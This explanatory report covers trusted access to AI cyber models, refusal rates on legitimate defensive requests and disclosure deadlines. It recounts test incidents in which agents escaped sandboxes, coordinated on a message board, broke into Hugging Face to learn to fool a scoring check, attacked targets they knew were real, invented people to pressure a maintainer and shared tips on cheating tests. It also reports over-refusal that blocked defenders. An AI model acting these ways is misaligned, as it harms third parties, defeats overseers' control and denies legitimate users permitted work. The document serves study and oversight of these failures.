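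OpenAI requires that an individual user's login secret never leave the physical key, and that the key prove what model of key it is when registered. According to OpenAI's help page, a user who has lost every login method but still has a recovery key must wait 48 hours to get back in. The delay gives the real owner time to notice an attempted account theft, but it could also lock out a defender during an attack. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many approved accounts attackers have taken over, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules are strict enough.

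Some people without approval will get past the classifiers instead. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such bypasses from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the bypass works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to discover. In Anthropic's example, a bypass that let a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021, would have been serious before anyone knew about the flaw but would score zero now that every scanner detects it.

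Restrictions on a model should loosen as other tools catch up with it. Anthropic applies this principle to Fable 5, whose classifiers are meant to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find. If a company keeps its old restrictions after attackers have an equal model, they still hinder defenders but no longer give them a head start.

### How often do models refuse legitimate work?

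The most detailed public figures come from Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They collected 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The three models they tested refused 12.2% of them. This includes answers too vague to be useful. The rate depended heavily on the task:

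| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when they asked for something risky, so the researchers also reworded refused requests to leave the claim out. The refusal rate on the same tasks then fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, since a model may answer on a second try, but the result fits a model that has learned to treat claims of permission as a trick.

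These rates come from three 2024 models, so they are not current. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6%. Attackers can pick the model that refuses least, while many defenders have to use the one their employer has approved. Refusals are a bigger problem for automated agents, because a person can rephrase a refused question during an attack, but an agent may leave the machine unprotected.

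Newer figures are scarce. OpenAI's August comparison of the Daybreak tiers covered only requests for advanced attack work. One of the published sample requests was for a Mac program that gets around the system's password store and decrypts a browser's cookies. A password thief would want such a program, so it is hard to call the refusal a mistake.

Anthropic describes what it blocks but doesn't say how often it blocks requests by mistake. It also deliberately blocks some harmless requests that it would prefer to allow, as a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic classes malware analysis as benign, but in October its help page still warned that classifiers might interrupt it.

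Researchers disagree about what to do instead. Campbell and colleagues want models to take a user's authorisation into account. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content rather than the user's stated intent. The framework scores how much the request contributes to an attack, how risky and complex it is, how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. Lying about intent therefore doesn't help a user, but the framework can't distinguish a penetration tester from a thief who sends the same request. Only a check outside the conversation can do that, so telling them apart depends on how well the companies vet people.

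### The researchers who lost their access

On 19 August 2026, several individual researchers discovered that OpenAI no longer recognised them as approved users of Daybreak Blue. They had received no warning. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one reported passing verification on 11 August. Another had used the programme for more than a month, and a third for one day.

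OpenAI replied in the thread that a "technical issue" had ended access for a limited set of users, who would have to verify themselves again. On its help page, OpenAI called the problem "our error" and apologised, but said that reapplying did not guarantee restored access.

Several users then failed the new check. Some wrote that they had passed the identity check but OpenAI's system still marked them ineligible, and that they couldn't start again after three attempts. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user says that support staff first confirmed a technical issue, then later said they couldn't restore the old approval or change the new result. According to OpenAI's help page at the time, users could not retry or appeal.

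OpenAI did not explain the error. Its help page says the company "corrected" an issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It may have approved people who didn't qualify, which would be a good reason to check them again. The users' posts also give only one side, and people who verified again without trouble had little reason to post. Still, a researcher who had been approved, removed by mistake and then refused could not find out why.

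Companies vetting the same person can also reach opposite decisions. A security researcher at a large company wrote in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* that Anthropic had approved them instantly, while OpenAI refused them even though they had passed its identity check. The two companies may have different criteria, or one of them may have made a mistake.

OpenAI has a reason not to tell applicants which check they failed, since fraudsters could use that information to adjust their next application. But staff could review disputed cases without revealing the checks, and OpenAI owes such a review most to people it had already approved. By late November, some applicants could try again if the system offered them the option. According to OpenAI, support staff still couldn't override or explain a refusal, and people in some regions couldn't get Daybreak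 at all. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after a week, which helps those who can supply better evidence but doesn't give them an independent review.

### Who gets left out

Policy researchers had anticipated much of this. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommended "differential access", in which developers restrict dangerous abilities but actively give them to defenders. It describes three approaches: Promote Access, Manage Access and Deny by Default. The choice depends on how capable the model is, how mature the defender's security is and how critical the organisation is. Typically, the more capable the model, the more mature a defender's security must be to get access.

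Requiring organisations to have mature security before they get access makes leaks less likely, but the organisations that most need help often have the weakest security. A water utility with one computer technician, for example, provides a critical service but doesn't have mature security. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that developers could give more defenders access by adding technical controls, and warns that some organisations are needlessly denied useful tools.

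Individual researchers can join only the lower tiers, and they may have to pay more. Anthropic says an approved researcher on its cheaper Pro plan could use Mythos 5.1 only by buying extra credits. A new testing firm may lack the track record it needs to qualify for exploit work.

In the blog post *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026) argues that restricting OpenAI's model helps companies that can afford the contracts, but leaves independent maintainers "on the receiving end of automated discovery tools". Large companies build their products on these volunteers' code, so they inherit any flaws that the volunteers can't fix in time. Services such as Anthropic's OSS Scanner partly answer this objection, because a project can get the findings without its maintainers being vetted.

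### Picking winners in the security industry

When OpenAI widened access in April 2026, its researcher Fouad Matin said that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Four months later, OpenAI was letting companies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its cyber models into their products and client services, Axios reported. A startup that sells a similar product but isn't a partner has to compete using a weaker or more restricted model.

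Anthropic's choices also gave its partners a head start over their competitors as well as over attackers. Anthropic announced on 21 August that Mythos 5 would soon be available in its partners' security tools, but in early October other companies could still only register their interest in building such products.

Both AI companies also sell security tools, so they may be vetting future competitors. There is no public evidence that either has refused a firm access for this reason. But Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion, which gives a firm that depends on its model a reason not to compete with it.

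OpenAI has a good practical reason to start with large firms. It argues in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that partners can bring its models into products that defenders already use. One agreement with a large security company can reach far more organisations than OpenAI could vet individually in a year. Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic also limits the power of each, as do open-weight models. The companies could make access fairer without weakening security much by publishing their criteria for partners and opening applications to everyone on the same day.

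### OpenAI's $1 billion

On 3 September, the day it released Astra, OpenAI promised $1 billion for defenders with small budgets. It had made a comparable promise of $10 million in February. The new money covers subsidised access to Daybreak, training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI is giving priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and similar groups, starting in the United States. It wants recipients to use the full amount within six months.

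The $1 billion figure for Daybreak overstates what OpenAI is giving up. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products. Running a model for a water company presumably costs OpenAI less than the list price, and some recipients may become paying customers. A free vulnerability search is still valuable to a utility that couldn't have bought one.

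Credits also don't remove the other barriers. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. And a utility with no security staff can't do much with a list of flaws. OpenAI seems to recognise this, since it began a pilot with MS-ISAC, an organisation that shares threat information among American public bodies, to train defenders and help them check and repair the flaws that models find. After attacks on American water systems, it had already offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, plus access and technical help. Some used this support to develop patches and confirm that they worked without shutting off the water.

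A week after the billion-dollar announcement, OpenAI promised to approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue at half price. This spares small towns most of the uncertainty of vetting. But Blue does not relax Astra's refusals, and governments that want Daybreak Red must apply separately and pay full price. A town with Blue therefore gets cheap access to a good model, but its attackers may have an open-weight model that writes exploits without refusing.

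### Which claims can outsiders check?

Public data can test some of the arguments for and against restrictions:

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they would need from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| The head start lasted about five months | Release dates and test scores of open-weight models | Whether any capable attacker got Mythos Preview earlier |
| Defenders used the time well | Published fixes in Firefox and open-source projects | How many serious flaws remain unfixed, including in private code |
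| Vetting keeps attackers out | Very little | Malicious applicants refused, approved accounts stolen |
| Safeguards block honest work | Refusals of a fixed set of defensive requests | Mistaken blocks in everyday use |
| Vetting is fair | Published rules and individual complaints | Refusals by region and type of applicant, and how many were mistakes |
| Subsidies reach small defenders | Who is eligible | Who received credits and how much they used |

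Even complete company records would not show how many attacks the restrictions prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The burden on defenders is much easier to measure. A researcher with access to each tier could send current models the requests from the student competition and count the refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic could run the same test and publish the results with each new model, next to the figures they already give for how well their safeguards stop attackers.

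## What happened when models under test broke into real systems?

In a cyber test, a model gets an attack task and plenty of time, usually with its safeguards off so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Other people's computers are then safe only if the test environment, or sandbox, contains the model. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each discovered that models under test had targeted real systems.

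### From a missing file to Hugging Face

OpenAI was running many copies of its models at once on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which models exploit real software flaws to retrieve a hidden flag. Each copy was a separate agent that was supposed to work alone. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the trouble, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that did. They found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet.

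OpenAI's technical report shows that the problem began two months before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent that lacks a file leaves a note for other agents in the software service. More notes follow and become a message board |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through the service. An OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run and its message board. They advise that the run need not stop |
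| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the service. OpenAI finds that they had administrator access, rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and break into the company's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is responsible |
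| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that have taken over one of its own research clusters |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the two cases, tells Hugging Face and informs the public |

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, studied the agents' messages and reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They counted about 1,200 agents on the July message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Some agents refused because they recognised the attack as unethical. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the board.

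Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring program to check how they got each flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scoring program didn't have the check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

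The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials for several internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets the company hosts. Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. The damage could have been much worse if the agents had tried to sabotage the software that other companies download from Hugging Face.

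AI that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts helped the company notice the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands, which shows how refusals can hinder a defender during an emergency. Hugging Face instead did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme.

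### What Anthropic and AISI found

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, all in test environments from Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out.

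- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real web domain. It broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and continued.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
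- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic at first called these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had arguably been reasonable to treat what they found as part of a simulation. It later withdrew much of that explanation. In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most replays. Anthropic now thinks its models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

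The follow-up also disclosed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four. That is probably right, but the replays show why testers can't rely on a model to notice when isolation has failed.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately left internet access on so that models could download tools, but it had never told the agents how they could and couldn't use it. Some task instructions also led agents to conclude wrongly that they could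 succeed only by going beyond the intended scope.

### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have prevented the attack?

OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards it uses for customers "would have detected" the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. It has some evidence for this, but detecting an attack does not necessarily prevent it.

It is plausible that the filters applied to customers would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym, but this doesn't help with testing, which requires turning those filters off.

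In experiments that the technical report calls preliminary, OpenAI also found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with the standard instructions and software of its products. A hundredfold reduction would have cut the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face to seven, who might never have organised such a large attack. The safeguard would have made the attack much less likely but would not have ruled it out, because a single agent found the exposed credentials and posted them for the others.

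OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved the system's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so detecting it was easier than detecting something new. Staff also received a warning on 27 June, but the run continued. The better monitor may therefore matter less than OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause the activity after a severe alarm unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false.

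Anthropic's tests showed that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents the company first reported. But a new monitor that reads models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its claim, since Wijk and colleagues did not see the company's report before publication or check its contents. The evidence gives some reassurance to people who use OpenAI's products, but much less about the safety of future tests, in which some of the same safeguards will have to be off.

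### New rules for testing

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also locked away the model's weights. During the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, it strengthened its research systems and tested their defences. The largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI published its findings on 26 August.

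OpenAI now requires code from models in high-risk tests to run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network controls, so that one flaw doesn't open a route to the internet. It also removed the software service from this part of its research systems. Whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing, its reasoning must be monitored. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

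AISI will now require testers to justify internet access. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved within the rules. Anthropic has set requirements that outside testers must meet before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

There is still no common standard linking these separate rules. In August, OpenAI (2026) promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent testers and other labs to improve shared practices, and said Irregular was preparing a white paper on running cyber tests safely. Even a short standard could help. It could require testers to confirm that the environment is sealed before each run, tell the model which systems it may attack, check that the task is solvable and name someone who must stop the run if an alarm sounds. Each of these points went wrong in at least one of the July cases.

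Stricter rules can also delay useful tests, as when AISI's highest-risk cyber tests were still on hold at Astra's release.

### Who had to be told?

No American law required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The closest law was California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if people are in imminent danger.

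The definition of an incident is narrow. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says that losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident also counts if a catastrophic risk materialises. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

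A report to California would not necessarily have informed the public either. According to CalMatters (2025), people can't obtain these reports through public-records requests, and the state won't start publishing its own report on incidents until 2027. Developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

California was still putting SB 53 into practice in November (Ziosi, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on reporting AI incidents (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once fought (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The EU's reporting duties are broader, but lawyers disagree about whether they cover testing. The Commission has questioned both companies.

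### Were the disclosures prompt and complete?

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public the next day. These disclosures came more than three weeks after staff had found the message board and let the test continue.

The first public account was also incomplete. OpenAI (2026) described an escape during a single evaluation and did not mention the message boards, the warnings in May and June or the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster. Some of this could wait for an investigation, and OpenAI published a detailed report five weeks later. But it gave outside researchers six days on site and limited them mostly to events between 7 and 13 July. They could not examine the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's systems or the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the researchers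 said they had disclosed any important removals.

In another case, which Reuters revealed in September, OpenAI's agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki for about two months to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour. Nolan reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after the Reuters story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. But two members of Congress had already asked the company whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face incident, and one of them said it refused to answer.

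Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* notes that it had still not reached one of the three by then. Because it published so quickly, Anthropic missed the fourth incident and misjudged its models' behaviour, but it corrected both mistakes publicly. The failure of its monitoring was more serious, since the January break-in went unnoticed until August.

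The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the attacks. They might never have known about the attacks if Anthropic hadn't searched its records, and no American law on AI incidents appears to have required that search. California could close part of this gap by requiring developers to keep and review records of cyber tests, and to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, even if nobody is hurt.

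## When an AI finds a flaw, who is told, and how soon?

Nobody can warn all of a program's users about a newly found flaw without also warning attackers. Companies that search for flaws therefore write disclosure policies, which determine who is told about a flaw and when. In November 2026, Google and Anthropic announced, three days apart, that they were shortening their disclosure deadlines. Both said they did so because AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

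### How 90 days became the norm

In the 1990s, researchers who privately reported a flaw to a software maker often got no reply. Some turned to full disclosure, publishing all the details immediately on mailing lists such as Bugtraq so that users could protect themselves and the maker had to act. Software makers wanted flaws kept secret until they had a fix, however long that took. Coordinated disclosure was a compromise between these positions.

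Outside coordinators help when a finder can't reach the maker, or when many companies use the same faulty code. The best known is CERT/CC, founded in 1988, which normally publishes flaws after 45 days even if no patch exists. Since 1999, public flaws have had CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, so that maintainers, scanning tools and hospital technicians can all use the same identifier for a flaw. OpenAI generally assigns these numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers, which users can't patch.

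In 2014, Google founded Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used software. For more than a decade before that, its researchers had let software makers set the timetable for fixes. Project Zero (2019) recalls that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team therefore gave every maker 90 days to fix a flaw, after which it would publish the details with or without a patch. By July 2025, it had set this deadline for 2,131 flaws, and only 95 had become public without a patch.

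An older paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, found no good data showing that embarrassment makes companies produce safer software. Project Zero's experience is some evidence that deadlines at least speed up repairs. One company responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But Project Zero acknowledges that some companies put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs.

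Project Zero has changed the details of its disclosure policy several times. Security Magazine reported on a "full 90-day" rule for 2020, and from 2021 the team published details 30 days after a patch if the patch met the deadline. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced that the team would also disclose that it had reported a flaw within about a week of doing so, naming the maker and product but giving no technical details. This lets companies that build on someone else's code watch for a fix they will need to pass on. Google applied the same rule to Big Sleep, its AI system for finding flaws.

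### Who hears about a flaw that Claude finds

For most of Anthropic's reviewed reports to maintainers, one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes the report. Anthropic also sends some findings without this check, for example when maintainers ask for them.

The public learns about each flaw in stages, through a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) runs. At first the dashboard shows only a date and a cryptographic hash of the finding. It adds the severity once the project's maintainer has the report. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure window closes, so until then attackers can't learn from the dashboard which project has the flaw.

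Members of Project Glasswing also use Anthropic's models to find flaws, and at first they had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026 Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public at their own discretion, as long as they disclosed responsibly, according to Quartz (2026). This mattered because a bank that finds a flaw in a shared library is rarely its only user.

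### Anthropic's new deadlines

On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set shorter deadlines for flaws the company reports on or after 1 January 2027. Flaws reported earlier keep their old deadlines.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of high- and critical-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of all other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
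| Turning to an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Suppose Anthropic reports a critical flaw on 4 January 2027 and no patch appears. Under the new rule, it publishes on 3 February instead of 4 April, as it would have under the old rule. If the maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic turns to a coordinator on 19 January instead of 3 February. That leaves 15 days before publication to reach someone, confirm the flaw and ship a fix.

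If the maintainer releases a patch on 20 January, Anthropic publishes full technical details on 19 February. The old rule would have given users until 6 March to install the patch. The policy's wording is confusing, though. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, noted in June that Anthropic aimed to share details at the deadline or when a patch came out, "whichever comes first", but also to wait after a patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps both rules but changes the time periods. The rules are compatible if Anthropic first publishes only an outline, but the policy doesn't define what an outline may contain.

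#### Exceptions and overdue reports

A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, which would move publication in the example to 17 February. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the extension is seven days. Anthropic will negotiate a separate timetable when a fix is hard to install, as in critical infrastructure, or requires a change to a technical standard that many products follow. It may also change deadlines in other unusual circumstances.

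When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating. This is sensible, since maintainers know how people use their software, but it also lets a maintainer gain 15 days by calling a serious flaw moderate.

The deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic didn't say which deadline applies to these findings.

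Anthropic had not enforced even its 90-day limit consistently. In June, Garrity counted ten flaws past the limit and still unpublished, with another 168 due within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it was still holding overdue reports on high- and critical-severity flaws. It gave the maintainers 30 more days before it would publish on its dashboard. Holding back may have protected users, but a deadline puts little pressure on maintainers if they expect the finder to ignore it. The effect of the 30-day rule will depend on whether Anthropic publishes in 2027.

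### How Google and OpenAI differ

Google is moving to a 30-day deadline more slowly. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it. The deadline is now 90 days and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

Project Zero also dropped the 14-day grace period and the extra 30 days after a patch. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so hiding the details afterwards gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team also has less time to negotiate, because it now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year. Makers often disputed whether a patch had fixed the problem, and with a fixed date nobody has to settle that dispute before publication.

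Under the new rule, if a maker patches a critical flaw on day 10, Anthropic will publish full details on day 40, while Project Zero currently waits until day 90. Google therefore gives users longer to install an early patch, even though it thinks keeping the details secret protects them very little. Once Google's window falls to 30 days, Anthropic will give users longer.

Google gives all flaws the same deadline because attackers are at least as likely to find a minor flaw as a serious one. That is true, but the expected harm also depends on how much damage a flaw can do. Maintainers with more reports than they can handle should fix the worst flaws first, and Anthropic's two deadlines make that easier.

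OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline. The company normally publishes a flaw only with the maker's consent, but it may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, the maker can't be reached or isn't acting with enough care, or the law requires publication. It may also share a flaw with CISA or another country's response team without consent.

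| | Anthropic, from January 2027 | Google's Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 30 or 45 days | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | No fixed time |
| Does severity matter? | Yes | No | No stated rule |
| Effect of an early patch | Full details 30 days after it | None | Usually still needs consent |
| Extra time for a maker close to a fix | 14 days on request | None by default | Case by case |
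| Flaws under attack | 7 days, with up to 7 more | 7 days | May publish at once |

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) said the company expected better AI to make such a policy necessary. The policy keeps the timing of disclosure flexible, so an unfixed flaw isn't published automatically. But Google's Project Zero gave up a similar approach because fixes took too long, and a maker that wants to delay a fix doesn't know when OpenAI will publish. Project Zero can also make exceptions to its deadline when publication would cause widespread harm, but its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports only five in 12 years.

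### How likely is it that someone else finds the flaw?

If nobody else will find a flaw, the maker can take its time. The case for shorter windows therefore depends on the rate of rediscovery. Suppose that on each day there is a small, constant chance r that someone else finds the flaw. The chance that somebody has found it within t days is then 1 − e^(−rt). Two made-up rates show how much difference r makes:

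| Illustrative rate | Found within 30 days | Found within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1/300 per day | About 10% | About 26% |
| r = 1/60 per day | About 39% | About 78% |

Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance of rediscovery by 16 percentage points at the lower rate and by 38 at the higher rate.

#### What researchers measured before AI

Most rates measured before AI were low. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes a study by RAND, an American research institute, of a private collection of exploits. Outsiders had a 5.7% chance of discovering a given flaw within a year and less than a 1% chance within 90 days. In the formula, 5.7% a year corresponds to an r of roughly 1/6,200, far below the value in either illustration. But the collection was small and may not have been typical.

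*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rediscovery rate of 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. For both products, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened in the first month after the original disclosure, so the daily chance of rediscovery was not constant, and a 30-day window would have ended too late to prevent most of them. Both studies probably missed some cases, because an attacker who finds a flaw has no reason to report it.

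#### What AI has changed

*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten models could find 95 real flaws that AI had already found. The best, a cheaper OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 in four passes, and the ten together found 85. Three inexpensive models found 70 between them for $66. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. In both tests, the researchers already knew that the code contained a flaw, whereas an attacker choosing among thousands of programs doesn't know which ones are flawed.

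The security vendor Echo got a very different result when it let models search more freely. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 together found 121 distinct potential issues in the same three open-source projects. Only one issue was flagged by all three models, while 83% were flagged by only one model.

Rediscovery could still be common even though three searches overlapped little, because many people are searching. If one search has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent searches will find it. *HoF-Bench* also found that the same model often missed a flaw on one pass and caught it on another. Still, Echo's result suggests that software contains many more flaws than any one search reveals, so an attacker may not find the one that a maintainer is fixing.

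Maintainers are already seeing duplicate reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, attributes them to several people running the same tools (Stenberg 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). Garrity describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for which AISLE had supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. He also found several flaws listed on Anthropic's dashboard that maintainers seemed to have patched before Anthropic told them.

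Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but it gave no figure in its announcement. It has sent maintainers thousands of reports, so it could publish how many described a flaw someone else had already reported, and how many days apart the reports were. The evidence supports a disclosure window shorter than 90 days, but without such data it can't show that 30 days is better than 45 or 60.

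### What if there is no fix yet?

A shorter disclosure window protects users only if it speeds up the fix. Suppose a maintainer would take 60 days to patch a flaw without a deadline. If the daily rate of rediscovery is r = 1/60, there is a 63% chance that someone else finds the flaw before the patch. If a 30-day deadline gets the patch released on day 30, that chance falls to 39%. If the maintainer still needs 60 days, publication on day 30 makes the flaw public 30 days before the patch.

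For the deadline to reduce the average risk, it would have to speed up about 61% of such maintainers. With r = 1/300, secrecy works better, so the figure rises to about 90%. This rough calculation overstates the risk of secrecy because it counts every rediscovery as an attacker's. It also overstates the risk of publication, since users who know about a flaw can sometimes protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature.

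Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers. Turning one of its reports into a working attack took a lot of skill and effort, and anyone capable of it could usually find another flaw. AI has weakened this argument because models can now do much of that work. The argument also depended on few flaws missing the deadline. By 2 November, maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported, although many of the reports were recent.

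Makers raised similar concerns when Google asked for their views. They said an immediate cut to the disclosure deadline would expose users while companies were still improving their repair processes. Companies might also fix a minor flaw with a deadline before a worse one that had none, or stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Google's gradual schedule is a reasonable response to all three concerns. The maintainers who receive Anthropic's reports got about six weeks' notice of a much sharper cut.

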